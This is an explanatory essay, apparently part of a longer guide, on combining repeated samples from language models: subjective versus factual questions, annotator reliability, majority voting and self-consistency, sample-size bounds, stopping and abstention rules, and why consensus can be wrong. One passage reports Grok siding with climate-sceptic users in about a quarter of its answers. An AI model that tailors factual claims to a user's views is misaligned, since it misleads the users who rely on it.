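*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why answers differ. *Ambiguity* means that missing information allows several interpretations, while *polyphony* means that several viewpoints are valid even when the meaning is clear. In the paper's examples from hate speech detection, "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because everyone understands it but people differ on whether it is hate speech. "Wow, they are such a great community" is both ambiguous and polyphonic, because it could be sincere or sarcastic, and readers who take it as sarcasm may still differ on how serious the insult is.

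The same distinction applies to the bridge and the voting age:

| | One valid view | Several valid views |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | In what year did the bridge first carry traffic? | Should 16-year-olds vote in national elections? |
| Ambiguous | When did the bridge open? | Should young people have more say? |

Supplying a missing detail can resolve an ambiguity but not a difference of viewpoint. When a question is both ambiguous and a matter of opinion, it makes sense to clarify it before summarizing views on it. Otherwise, a summary of views on whether young people should have more say might present a supporter of school councils and an opponent of voting at 16 as disagreeing, when they may not.

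Khurana and colleagues reviewed how 64 papers evaluate models on subjective tasks and found that researchers had largely neglected the distinction between subjective questions and those with one correct answer. They want a model to recognise whether, how and why an input is subjective before it tries to represent different views. For ambiguity, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes listing a question's possible interpretations instead of generating many answers and measuring how much they vary. This required less computation and detected ambiguity better, because variation in the answers also reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

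### Disagreement that comes from mistakes

People can also disagree about a clear question with one correct answer because some of them are careless or ill-informed. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, studied annotators, people who label text for training models. The accuracy of 203 annotators ranged from 20% to 98% on one collection of sentences from film reviews.

One of their simulations has an annotator who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 10% of the time. If the three err independently, at least two of them give the correct label only about 17% of the time, so a majority rarely forms behind it. Their method, REALM, estimates each annotator's reliability while it trains the model. It treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

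$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta\, P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

Here β is the annotator's estimated reliability, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of possible labels. When β is close to 0, the formula treats the label as almost entirely a guess, so it has little effect on the model. On three collections of real labels, REALM beat the best of several alternatives, including majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers deliberately combined the most and least accurate annotators, which favours a method that estimates each annotator's reliability.

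REALM works only if a correct label exists. On a question such as what the voting age should be, it could treat people with a minority view as unreliable and discount their answers. The researchers' own data already raises this problem, because two of the three datasets concern whether Wikipedia comments are toxic or contain a personal attack. Khurana and colleagues hold that readers with different backgrounds can validly differ about what is offensive. A disagreement between labels can therefore be an error or a difference of viewpoint, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

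### Two ways to sort a question wrongly

A majority vote on a value question reports one side as the answer, even when the model's answers conflict. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, wording each question three ways and taking the majority answer. Eight of the nine models favoured India by majority vote when asked which side is justified in its dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir, but seven of those eight gave the opposite answer to at least one wording.

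The vote suited the researchers, who wanted to find out which way each model leans. But someone who asked about Kashmir and got only "India" would not learn that the same model had also favoured Pakistan. Taking more samples makes the minority answer even less likely to appear. If 70% of a model's answers on the voting age are "No", a vote over three samples returns "No" 78% of the time, and a vote over 25 returns it 98%.

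The opposite mistake is *false balance*, which means presenting opposing positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a writer who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but adds that others may reasonably go on questioning it. Similarly, if the town's records show that the bridge opened in 1932, writing "some sources say 1932 and others 1934" presents the wrong date as equally credible. A good answer can mention 1934 as long as it makes clear that this date is wrong.

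On well-known science, current models mostly avoid false balance. Timoneda scored answers about climate change from 0 to 10, with 10 for the scientific consensus, and four of the six systems gave sceptics and non-sceptics nearly the same answer. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 with users who had revealed no view but 6.8 with strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics fully sided with them. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three other models shifted to false balance when users expressed scepticism, and Llama asserted the consensus about three times as often.

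### Splitting a question that mixes fact and value

Suppose that somebody asks a model ten times whether the town should ban lorries from its bridge, and gets these invented answers:

| Answer | Main reason | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ban them | Lorries are cracking the arches | 4 |
| Ban them | Lorries make the riverside noisy | 2 |
| Allow them | Lorries do no damage | 3 |
| Allow them | A detour would hurt local firms | 1 |

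The majority vote is 6 to 4 for a ban. But seven of the ten samples depend on a factual question, whether lorries damage the bridge. A user can ask the model that question separately and take a majority vote as a provisional answer, though an engineer's inspection would be much better evidence.

If the inspection finds no damage, four of the six samples in favour of a ban lose their main reason. The model might have given other reasons if it had known the result, so the user should not conclude that the ban now wins by 2 to 1. The user should state the finding and then ask how the town should weigh a quieter riverside against what a detour would cost local firms. That question calls for opinion aggregation, ideally using the views of residents and firms rather than samples from a model. The final answer would then give one finding about the damage and a fair account of the views on noise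 and cost.

Sometimes a single word makes a question partly about values. Engineers may be able to estimate the chance that the bridge will fail in a given year, but whether it is "safe" also depends on how much risk people will accept. Even after a question is split, the majority view on each part can lead to a conclusion that most of the same people reject, as with the three authors in the previous section.

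### Who decides the disputed cases

The developer of a commercial chatbot largely decides which questions have a correct answer. Timoneda points out that developers cannot write rules for political answers without making this choice. OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec and Anthropic as a constitution, but annotators add their own judgement and companies disclose only part of the process. Governments can also influence the choice. China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered in China's favour on all five of their questions about the country, while the other models mostly answered against it. One of these questions was whether China is violating human rights in Xinjiang, which is at least partly a question of fact.

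Researchers make similar choices when they design tests. Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to label which topics were controversial, then checked the labels with human raters. Timoneda set a neutral target for abortion and Catalan independence but a target of 10 for climate change. If a system answered that Catalonia's status should be resolved within the constitutional framework, he counted the answer as leaning towards Spanish unity. Someone who thinks any fair process has to follow the constitution might call the same answer neutral.

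Leaving the decision to experts or the public also has problems. Expert agreement is good evidence on the effects of lorries, but engineers have no special authority over how much a quiet riverside is worth, and somebody still has to choose the experts. A public vote can show what residents want but not whether the arches are cracking. Whoever decides can at least state the choice and the reason, such as "We treat the damage as settled because of the May inspection", so that a reader who disagrees has something specific to challenge.

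## Taking a majority vote

If a question has one correct answer, the next step is to sample the model several times and count how often each answer appears. The harder parts are deciding how many samples are enough and whether two differently worded replies give the same answer.

### The procedure

1. Write the prompt, and ask for the final answer in a fixed form, such as a last line reading "The answer is 1932", so that a program can find it.
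2. Choose a temperature above 0, so that the samples can differ. Roitman gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range.
3. Draw the samples, each in a fresh conversation.
4. Extract the final answer from each sample.
5. Merge answers that mean the same thing, such as "1932" and "in the year 1932", or 0.5 and 1/2.
6. Count the samples for each answer.
7. Break any tie with a rule chosen beforehand, such as a random draw.
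8. Return the answer with the most samples, or abstain if its lead is too small.

The experiments in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* used a temperature of 0.7 throughout. Picking the best temperature for each task afterwards would have added at most 4 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, but up to 16.9 points for weaker models. Someone using a weak model may therefore gain from trying several temperatures on questions whose answers they already know.

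A majority vote also needs a rule for replies without a readable answer. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (*Best-of-∞*, 2026) removed them before counting, which helped some of the weaker models. Liu, Li and colleagues (*BARS*, 2026) counted malformed replies as errors.

Two samples are no better than one because they tie whenever they disagree. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the probability that both samples give it is p², and the probability that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p). A random draw breaks the tie and picks that answer half the time, so its total probability of winning is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. In the BARS experiments, accuracy was the same with one sample as with two, at 81.2% on one test and 48.8% on another.

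### Self-consistency

Researchers call this method *self-consistency* when each sample contains a chain of reasoning and the vote counts only the final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They started from *chain-of-thought prompting*, which shows a model a few worked solutions so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. The standard practice was to take the most likely token at every step, which produces a single chain, and one mistake in that chain could make the answer wrong.

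One of their questions concerns Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? At temperature 0, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

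Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. The newer results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from *Rethinking Neural Thickets*, use 50 samples. The datasets are GSM8K (school-level word problems), AQuA (algebra questions), ARC-challenge (science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ROCStories (short stories).

| Model | Test | One answer at temperature 0 | Majority vote |
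|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| PaLM-540B | AQuA | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| PaLM-540B | ARC-challenge | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | ROCStories | 65.2% | 65.3% |

Voting tends to help less when a model already does well. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) took ten samples per question on six short-answer tests. Voting raised average accuracy from 64.3% to 72.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 81.4% to 82.7% for a 70-billion-parameter one. A very weak model may also gain little. UL2, the smallest model in the 2022 experiments, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

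Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned higher probability. With probabilities adjusted for length, this gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, practically the same as a plain count. The model assigned about the same probability to correct and incorrect samples, so the weights did little to favor correct answers.

Varying the prompt helped less than sampling repeatedly from one prompt. With another Google model, LaMDA-137B, the researchers put the worked examples in 40 different orders and took one answer at temperature 0 from each. The model scored 17.1% on GSM8K without a vote, 19.2% with a vote over those answers, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 samples from one prompt. But reordering examples is a smaller change than rewording the question, so this result is not a reason to avoid rephrasing an important question.

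A vote over final answers does not check the reasoning behind them. PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city named Albany. It correctly answered "no" in two samples, but one of them supported the answer with slightly inaccurate population figures. Anyone who also needs the explanation has to check it separately.

### Two possible answers: Condorcet's jury theorem

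The mathematics of voting on facts is much older than language models. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet considered a jury whose members vote between two options, one of them correct. Suppose that each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the number of jurors, n, is odd. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

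Each term is the probability that exactly k jurors are right. With five jurors and p = 0.6, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem says that if p is above one half, the majority is more reliable than a single juror and approaches certainty as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less reliable than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches zero. The same figures apply to samples from a model:

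| Samples | Vote is right if each sample is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The independence assumption is doubtful for real jurors, who may all have heard the same misleading witness. Samples drawn in separate conversations are independent in a narrow sense, because the computer uses fresh random numbers each time. But they all come from the same model, and anything it has learned wrongly is already reflected in p.

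The value p is the model's accuracy on one particular question, not its score on a test, and a test score alone does not show how much a vote will help. Suppose two models each score 60% on a test of yes-or-no questions. The first answers each question correctly in 60% of samples, so a vote over 25 samples raises its score to 85%. The second always answers 60% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Its samples never disagree on any question, so voting leaves its score at 60%.

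### More than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one needs only more votes than any other answer to win, not a majority. Suppose, as Roitman does, that a model is right 30% of the time. If it gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the correct answer leads each of them by 20 points, and a vote over enough samples will almost always return it.

How large is large enough? The answer depends on the margin, written here as Δ, and on the number of possible answers, K. The derivation compares the most common answer with one rival at a time:

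1. Score each sample +1 if it gives the most common answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 if it gives anything else. The expected score is the difference between the two shares, which is at least Δ.
2. The rival can tie or win only if the n scores add up to zero or less, which means that their average falls short of its expected value by at least Δ.
3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, says that for scores between −1 and 1 this happens with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2).
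4. There are K − 1 rivals. The chance that at least one of them ties or wins is no more than the sum of their separate chances.

The chance that the vote misses the most common answer is therefore limited by

$$P(\text{miss}) \leq (K-1)\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this argument to show that majority voting converges as samples accumulate. To keep the chance of a miss below 5%, it is enough to have

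$$n \geq \frac{2\ln\big((K-1)/0.05\big)}{\Delta^2}$$

If three answers have shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the margin is 0.40 and the formula gives 7.38 / 0.16, or 47 samples after rounding up. If the shares are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the margin is 0.10 and the formula gives 7.38 / 0.01, or about 740 samples.

These figures are on the safe side. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a sharper version that replaces Δ²/2 with −ln(1 − (√u − √v)²), where u and v are the shares of the most common answer and the runner-up. The improvement is greatest when the probability is spread over many answers:

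| Shares | Margin | Samples by the simple bound | Samples by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 47 | 33 |
| 0.30 and seven of 0.10 | 0.20 | 248 | 90 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.10 | 738 | 587 |

Even the sharper bound overestimates the number of samples needed. For the first row, summing over all possible outcomes gives a failure rate of about 4.5% with 17 samples and random tie-breaks. For the last row, a normal approximation suggests that about 215 samples are enough.

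However it is calculated, the number of samples needed depends on the square of the margin Δ, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that voting is limited in this way, since on some questions even 1/Δ² samples leave a substantial chance of failure. They also show that if a program can reliably recognise the correct answer, one correct sample is enough, and the number of samples needed grows only as 1/Δ. It is therefore better to check the candidates than to take a vote when checking is easy, as it is for the solution to an equation.

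All these guarantees concern the model's most common answer, which may be false. Li and Long also prove that if a wrong answer leads the correct one by γ, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer is at most exp(−nγ²/2), which shrinks as the number of samples n grows. Roitman's statement that accuracy always improves with more samples is therefore too strong, although it may hold on average over a test.

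### When to stop sampling

The formulas above use the margin, which nobody knows before sampling. A fixed number of samples is too large for easy questions and too small for close ones, so it makes sense to look at the answers as they arrive and decide when to stop.

A simple rule is to stop once the leading answer is three votes ahead. The bridge samples in the first section came in the order 1932, 1932, 1934, 1932, 1932, so the rule would have stopped after five, at 4 to 1. If there are only two answers, with shares of 60% and 40%, the more common one gets three votes ahead first with probability 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)³), or 77%. The rule takes about eight samples on average, while a fixed vote needs 13 to do equally well. With shares of 90% and 10%, the rule returns the more common answer more than 99.8% of the time and stops after three samples in about 73% of cases.

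Li and Long tested this stopping rule on GSM8K using Qwen2.5-7B, with a limit of nine samples. On questions set aside for the final test, the rule's error rate matched that of a fixed vote over 17 samples. They used a separate set of questions to calculate upper limits on the average number of tokens used per question: 1,755 for the stopping rule and 5,458 for the fixed vote.

Komiyama and colleagues use probabilities instead of a fixed lead. After each sample, their program estimates the probability P that the current leader really is the most common answer in the model's answer distribution, allowing for answers that have not appeared yet. It then computes a *Bayes factor*, a measure of how strongly the data support that conclusion:

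$$\text{Bayes factor} \approx s \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here, s is the number of distinct answers so far. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or when the number of samples reaches a maximum, which was 100 in the experiments.

This saves samples because a few unanimous answers can be better evidence than a larger number of divided ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two possible years and no initial reason to favour either. Three samples that all give 1932 make it 94% probable that 1932 is the more common answer, while ten samples that split 7 to 3 in favour of 1932 make it only 89% probable.

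With the open model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this rule used an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten to match a fixed hundred. Komiyama and colleagues report that it reduced computation by a factor of two to five. Computation fell less than the number of samples because the rule stops early mainly on easy questions, where replies tend to be short anyway.

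Checking the count after every sample raises the chance of a false conclusion, though. If two answers are equally likely, at 50% each, one of them will sooner or later get three votes ahead by luck, and the simple rule will end sampling as if there were a real winner. An *anytime-valid* method keeps the chance of a false conclusion below a chosen level no matter when the user stops.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan introduced one such method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, in 2025. A martingale is a mathematical model of a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. This fact can be used to test whether the leading answer is truly ahead, by placing imaginary bets on it that would be fair, or worse than fair, if it were not. If the imaginary £1 grows to £20, either the answer is truly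 ahead or an event with a probability of at most 5% has happened.

*CITE* (2026), another paper on the statistics of self-consistency, points out that this certificate is stricter than a majority vote. The leading answer must beat its closest rival and also outnumber the long tail of rarer answers combined. An answer with 30% against seven rivals at 10% each would win a vote over many samples but could not earn the certificate.

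Liu and colleagues compared stopping rules in the BARS experiments, drawing up to 16 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on each of 80 GSM8K questions and 80 questions from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. The martingale certificate used an average of 15.8 samples on both tests. Early-stopping self-consistency, which stops once all the samples in a small batch agree, used an average of 4.3 on GSM8K and 6.0 on MATH with batches of three. Both methods were as accurate as using all 16 samples. A simple rule therefore seems preferable for everyday use when the number of samples is limited. A certificate makes more sense when someone has to demonstrate how reliable the vote is and can draw hundreds of samples.

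### When to refuse

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was highly correlated with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, so a narrow win is a reason for caution. The simplest policy is to set a minimum share or lead for the winning answer and abstain if it falls short.

BARS, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes this decision while it samples. After each sample, it estimates the margin and an uncertainty range around it, which narrows as samples accumulate. If the bottom of the range is above a threshold, BARS continues only until several answers in a row agree, then returns the majority answer. If this has not happened by a set point, BARS calculates the bound (K − 1)exp(−nΔ²/2), using the bottom of the range as Δ and the number of remaining samples as n, and refuses to answer if the result is above the error rate the user will accept.

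| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Questions BARS answered | 65 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a 16-sample vote on all 80 | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Average samples used by BARS | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Refused questions the 16-sample vote got right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

The accuracy gains are too small to be statistically reliable with 80 questions per test, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The last row shows that about two thirds of the questions BARS refused had a correct majority answer, so refusing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may well be true for questions about drug doses, but probably not for trivia questions.

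Those results come from a practical version of BARS without a proven guarantee. A certified version exists, but with ten possible answers and a true margin of 0.4, it needs at least about 2,000 samples before it can settle on an answer. If the user knew the margin in advance, the simple bound would require only 65. The certified version uses most of the extra samples to estimate the margin and to guard against false alarms from repeated checks.

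### Voting on longer answers

Counting works best when answers are short. Two good explanations of why a bridge closed may share few words, and a program that looks only for exact matches would count them as different answers. The easiest solution is to ask for a short conclusion after each explanation and take the vote on the conclusions. When the whole text matters, the program has to compare meanings.

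One option, Universal Self-Consistency, is to show a language model all the samples and ask it to choose the one most consistent with the others. Another is to pick the sample that shares the most words with the rest. A third, Oh and Lee's *latent self-consistency*, uses the model's internal representation of each text.

They add six trained "summary tokens" to the end of each finished reply. The model processes these tokens and produces a list of numbers for each reply. Training adjusts the summary tokens so that replies with the same answer get similar lists and replies with different answers get dissimilar ones, while the rest of the model stays unchanged. The program then measures the similarity S between each pair of replies, on a scale where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and gives reply i the score

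$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

where N is the number of replies. The exponential makes close matches count for much more than loose ones. A similarity of 0.9 adds about 6.0 to the sum and a similarity of 0.1 adds about 1.2. The reply with the highest score wins, so the method returns one of the original samples and does not write a new text.

With ten samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, latent self-consistency chose a reply from the true majority group 93% of the time, averaged over seven tests. The rate was 80% for word overlap, 79% for Universal Self-Consistency and 75% for a random choice. Latent self-consistency added at most 0.9% to the running time, while Universal Self-Consistency added 7% to 18%.

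Recognizing the majority more reliably improved quality only slightly. On long-answer tests, the same Llama model averaged 65.2% with latent self-consistency and 64.8% with Universal Self-Consistency. With Qwen3-8B, simple word overlap did slightly better than either. On short answers, latent self-consistency was about as accurate as an ordinary vote. Latent self-consistency also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial chatbots do not have.

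Choosing a single reply has another drawback, since the best sample may still contain a false sentence that the other samples lack. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, therefore vote on parts of replies. Suppose that five samples describe the bridge. All five call it a steel bridge, four date it to 1932 and one to 1934, and two name an architect but disagree about who it was. The method builds a *consensus graph*, a map of where the samples agree and diverge, in three steps:

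1. An algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences lines up the five texts and finds the stretches of wording that all of them share.
2. Between those stretches, a second language model groups passages that mean the same thing.
3. The program keeps each passage that appears in at least a chosen fraction of the samples, and the second model repairs the grammar.

With a threshold of 60%, the final text would say that the bridge is made of steel and opened in 1932, and would not mention an architect. If too few fragments survive to make a coherent text, the second model can decline to answer. On questions with a false premise or no known answer, the method raised the abstention rate by up to 56%, and it sometimes abstained even when none of the original samples had.

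On biographies, the method also raised the share of statements that a reference text supported. The size of the gain is unclear, because the maximum is 31% in the paper's abstract and 56% in its introduction. Repairing the grammar seems to change little of the content. In a manual check of 25 biographies, the second model dropped one claim and added none.

Voting on each passage is safest when the statements are independent, like the facts in a biography. Otherwise, the majority's answers to separate questions can contradict each other, as in the example of the three authors and the trams. A mathematical proof assembled from popular steps might be invalid. For reasoning tasks, Ghosh and colleagues instead use the graph to find where samples diverge, ask the model to look for errors there, and discard the faulty attempts before the model writes a final answer. This method scored up to 6 percentage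 points higher on MATH than majority voting and self-checking without the graph.

### Combining ranked answers

It is sometimes useful for a model to give several answers ranked by plausibility. A doctor, for example, may want to know the second and third most likely causes of a symptom, which a vote on first choices would discard. *Robust Knowledge Extraction from Large Language Models using Social Choice Theory* (Potyka, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a solution from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences.

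Their rule, the *partial Borda count*, handles lists that do not all contain the same candidates. In each list, a candidate gets

$$2 \times (\text{candidates ranked below it}) + (\text{candidates it cannot be compared with})$$

Candidates on a list rank above those missing from it, and the missing ones cannot be compared with each other. The program adds up each candidate's points over all the lists. The rule is attractive partly because a candidate who is the only winner in each of two batches of lists also wins when the batches are combined.

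Potyka and colleagues asked ChatGPT five times what might explain a stinging pain in the forefoot of a 20-year-old runner whose foot was swollen and stiff. The five lists contained 12 different causes. Overuse injury came first in four lists and earned 22 points in each, two for each of the 11 causes below it. It was missing from the fourth list, where it earned 6 points, one for each of the six other missing causes. This gave it a total of 94. Footwear problems came second with 80 and infection third with 70, although neither came first in any list. Stress fracture, which came first in the fourth list but appeared in no other, got only 47.

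The scores are useful for ranking the causes, but Potyka and colleagues warn that they are not probabilities of being right. The result also depends on which causes count as the same. Their automated version matches each cause to a prepared list by similarity of meaning and discards any cause without a close match, so a rare but correct diagnosis could be lost before the count. In the runner's case, the researchers merged synonyms by hand but kept "overuse injury" and "stress fracture" separate, even though the sample reply they print gives stress fracture as an example of an overuse injury. Merging the two would have put overuse injury first in all five lists.

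## When the most common answer is wrong

The margin bound covers only how reliably a vote finds the model's most common answer, and that answer may be false. A user who can't look up the correct answer needs to know how far to trust agreement among samples, and what to do when that agreement may be misleading.

### Frequency as a guide to correctness

Answers that a model gives more often tend to be right more often. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single indisputable answer, such as who won a certain engineering award in 2010. They asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1. For every model, the most frequent answer was more likely to be right when it made up a larger share of the samples. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model,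 accuracy roughly equaled that share, so an answer that made up 70% of the samples was right about 70% of the time.

Those models are from 2024, and the link can be much weaker on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Across models and prompts, the correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

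Agreement was most misleading for GPT-4.1, the largest model. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the majority was wrong in 28% of the high-agreement cases. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions, but its samples agreed more often. The participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions and again found more agreement without more accuracy.

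Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 new samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but the majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, when an even spread would give 25%. If all 50 samples use the same order, the order may bias them all in the same way, and you can't detect that bias from how much they agree.

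### When extra samples bring no gain

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether sampling could make models more truthful on questions without an easy check. They drew 25 samples per setting from each of five open models and combined them in five ways, including a majority vote. All the questions had two possible answers. They covered general facts (BoolQ), common sense, expert problems from Humanity's Last Exam, and events that happened after the models' training data ended. No method consistently beat a single sample. Here are the majority-vote results at temperature 1 for two of the four sets:

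| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, vote over 25 | Humanity's Last Exam, one sample | Humanity's Last Exam, vote over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

The experiment rules out a large, dependable gain but not a small one. It used only 100 questions from BoolQ and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, so most of the vote accuracies have a margin of error of 8 to 14 percentage points. But *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result: when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checked news statements, one answer at a low temperature was as reliable as a majority vote over five.

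Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame *correlated errors*, wrong answers that tend to coincide, so adding votes does not cancel them out. To test whether models agree even when knowledge cannot help them, they generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. This measure already accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter would not explain the result. The models apparently responded to the strings themselves in similar ways.

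Majority voting can improve accuracy in mathematics without a verifier, such as a proof checker, to filter out wrong answers. The self-consistency gains on school word problems came from counting final answers alone. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, also used no verifier, and a vote over eight samples raised accuracy on competition mathematics by an average of 3.5 percentage points for models that did not reason at length and 1.1 points for models that did. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues credit verifiers for the success of voting in mathematics. Verifiers can make extra samples more useful, but these gains need another explanation.

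The form of the questions is a better explanation. A correct answer can win with less than half the samples if the wrong answers differ from one another, but on a yes-or-no question all wrong answers are the same, so the correct one needs more than half. Binary questions are therefore unfavourable for majority voting when the model is usually wrong, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for these methods.

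Wrong answers in mathematics sometimes agree with each other, though. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH collection. On the problems where the most common answer was wrong, one answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong samples. But these problems made up only 4% to 26% of the total, depending on the model. Voting can still raise the overall score, even when nobody can verify the answers, because the correct answer is the most common one on enough of the problems where samples disagree.

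### A higher average with losses on most questions

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on many individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, then compared the chance that one sample is right with the chance that a vote over 64 is right for each question.

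| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Ten invented questions show how both can happen. On six, a single sample is right with probability 0.2 and most wrong samples give the same answer. On the other four, a single sample is right with probability 0.6.

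| | One sample | Vote over many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Six questions | 0.2 | 0 |
| Four questions | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Voting lowers accuracy by 0.2 on each of six questions but raises it by 0.4 on each of four. In the GPQA results, too, the largest gains were bigger than the largest losses. Qwen's largest gain in accuracy on a single question was 66 percentage points, and its largest loss was 47.

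Despite these losses, voting gives more correct answers in total than accepting one random sample. But if somebody can check the candidates, voting discards correct minority answers that a check would have found. Users whose questions differ from those in the test may also do worse than the average suggests. For Qwen, voting lowered accuracy on 67% of the chemistry questions and 37% of the biology questions, though there were only 19 biology questions.

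Bahuguna tried to use agreement to decide when a full vote was worthwhile. His program drew eight samples, returned the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. For Qwen, this gave 36.8% accuracy with about 40 samples on average, almost the same accuracy as always using 64. This is as expected, since a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer when eight samples agree strongly. Even in the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right just 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than in its low-agreement group.

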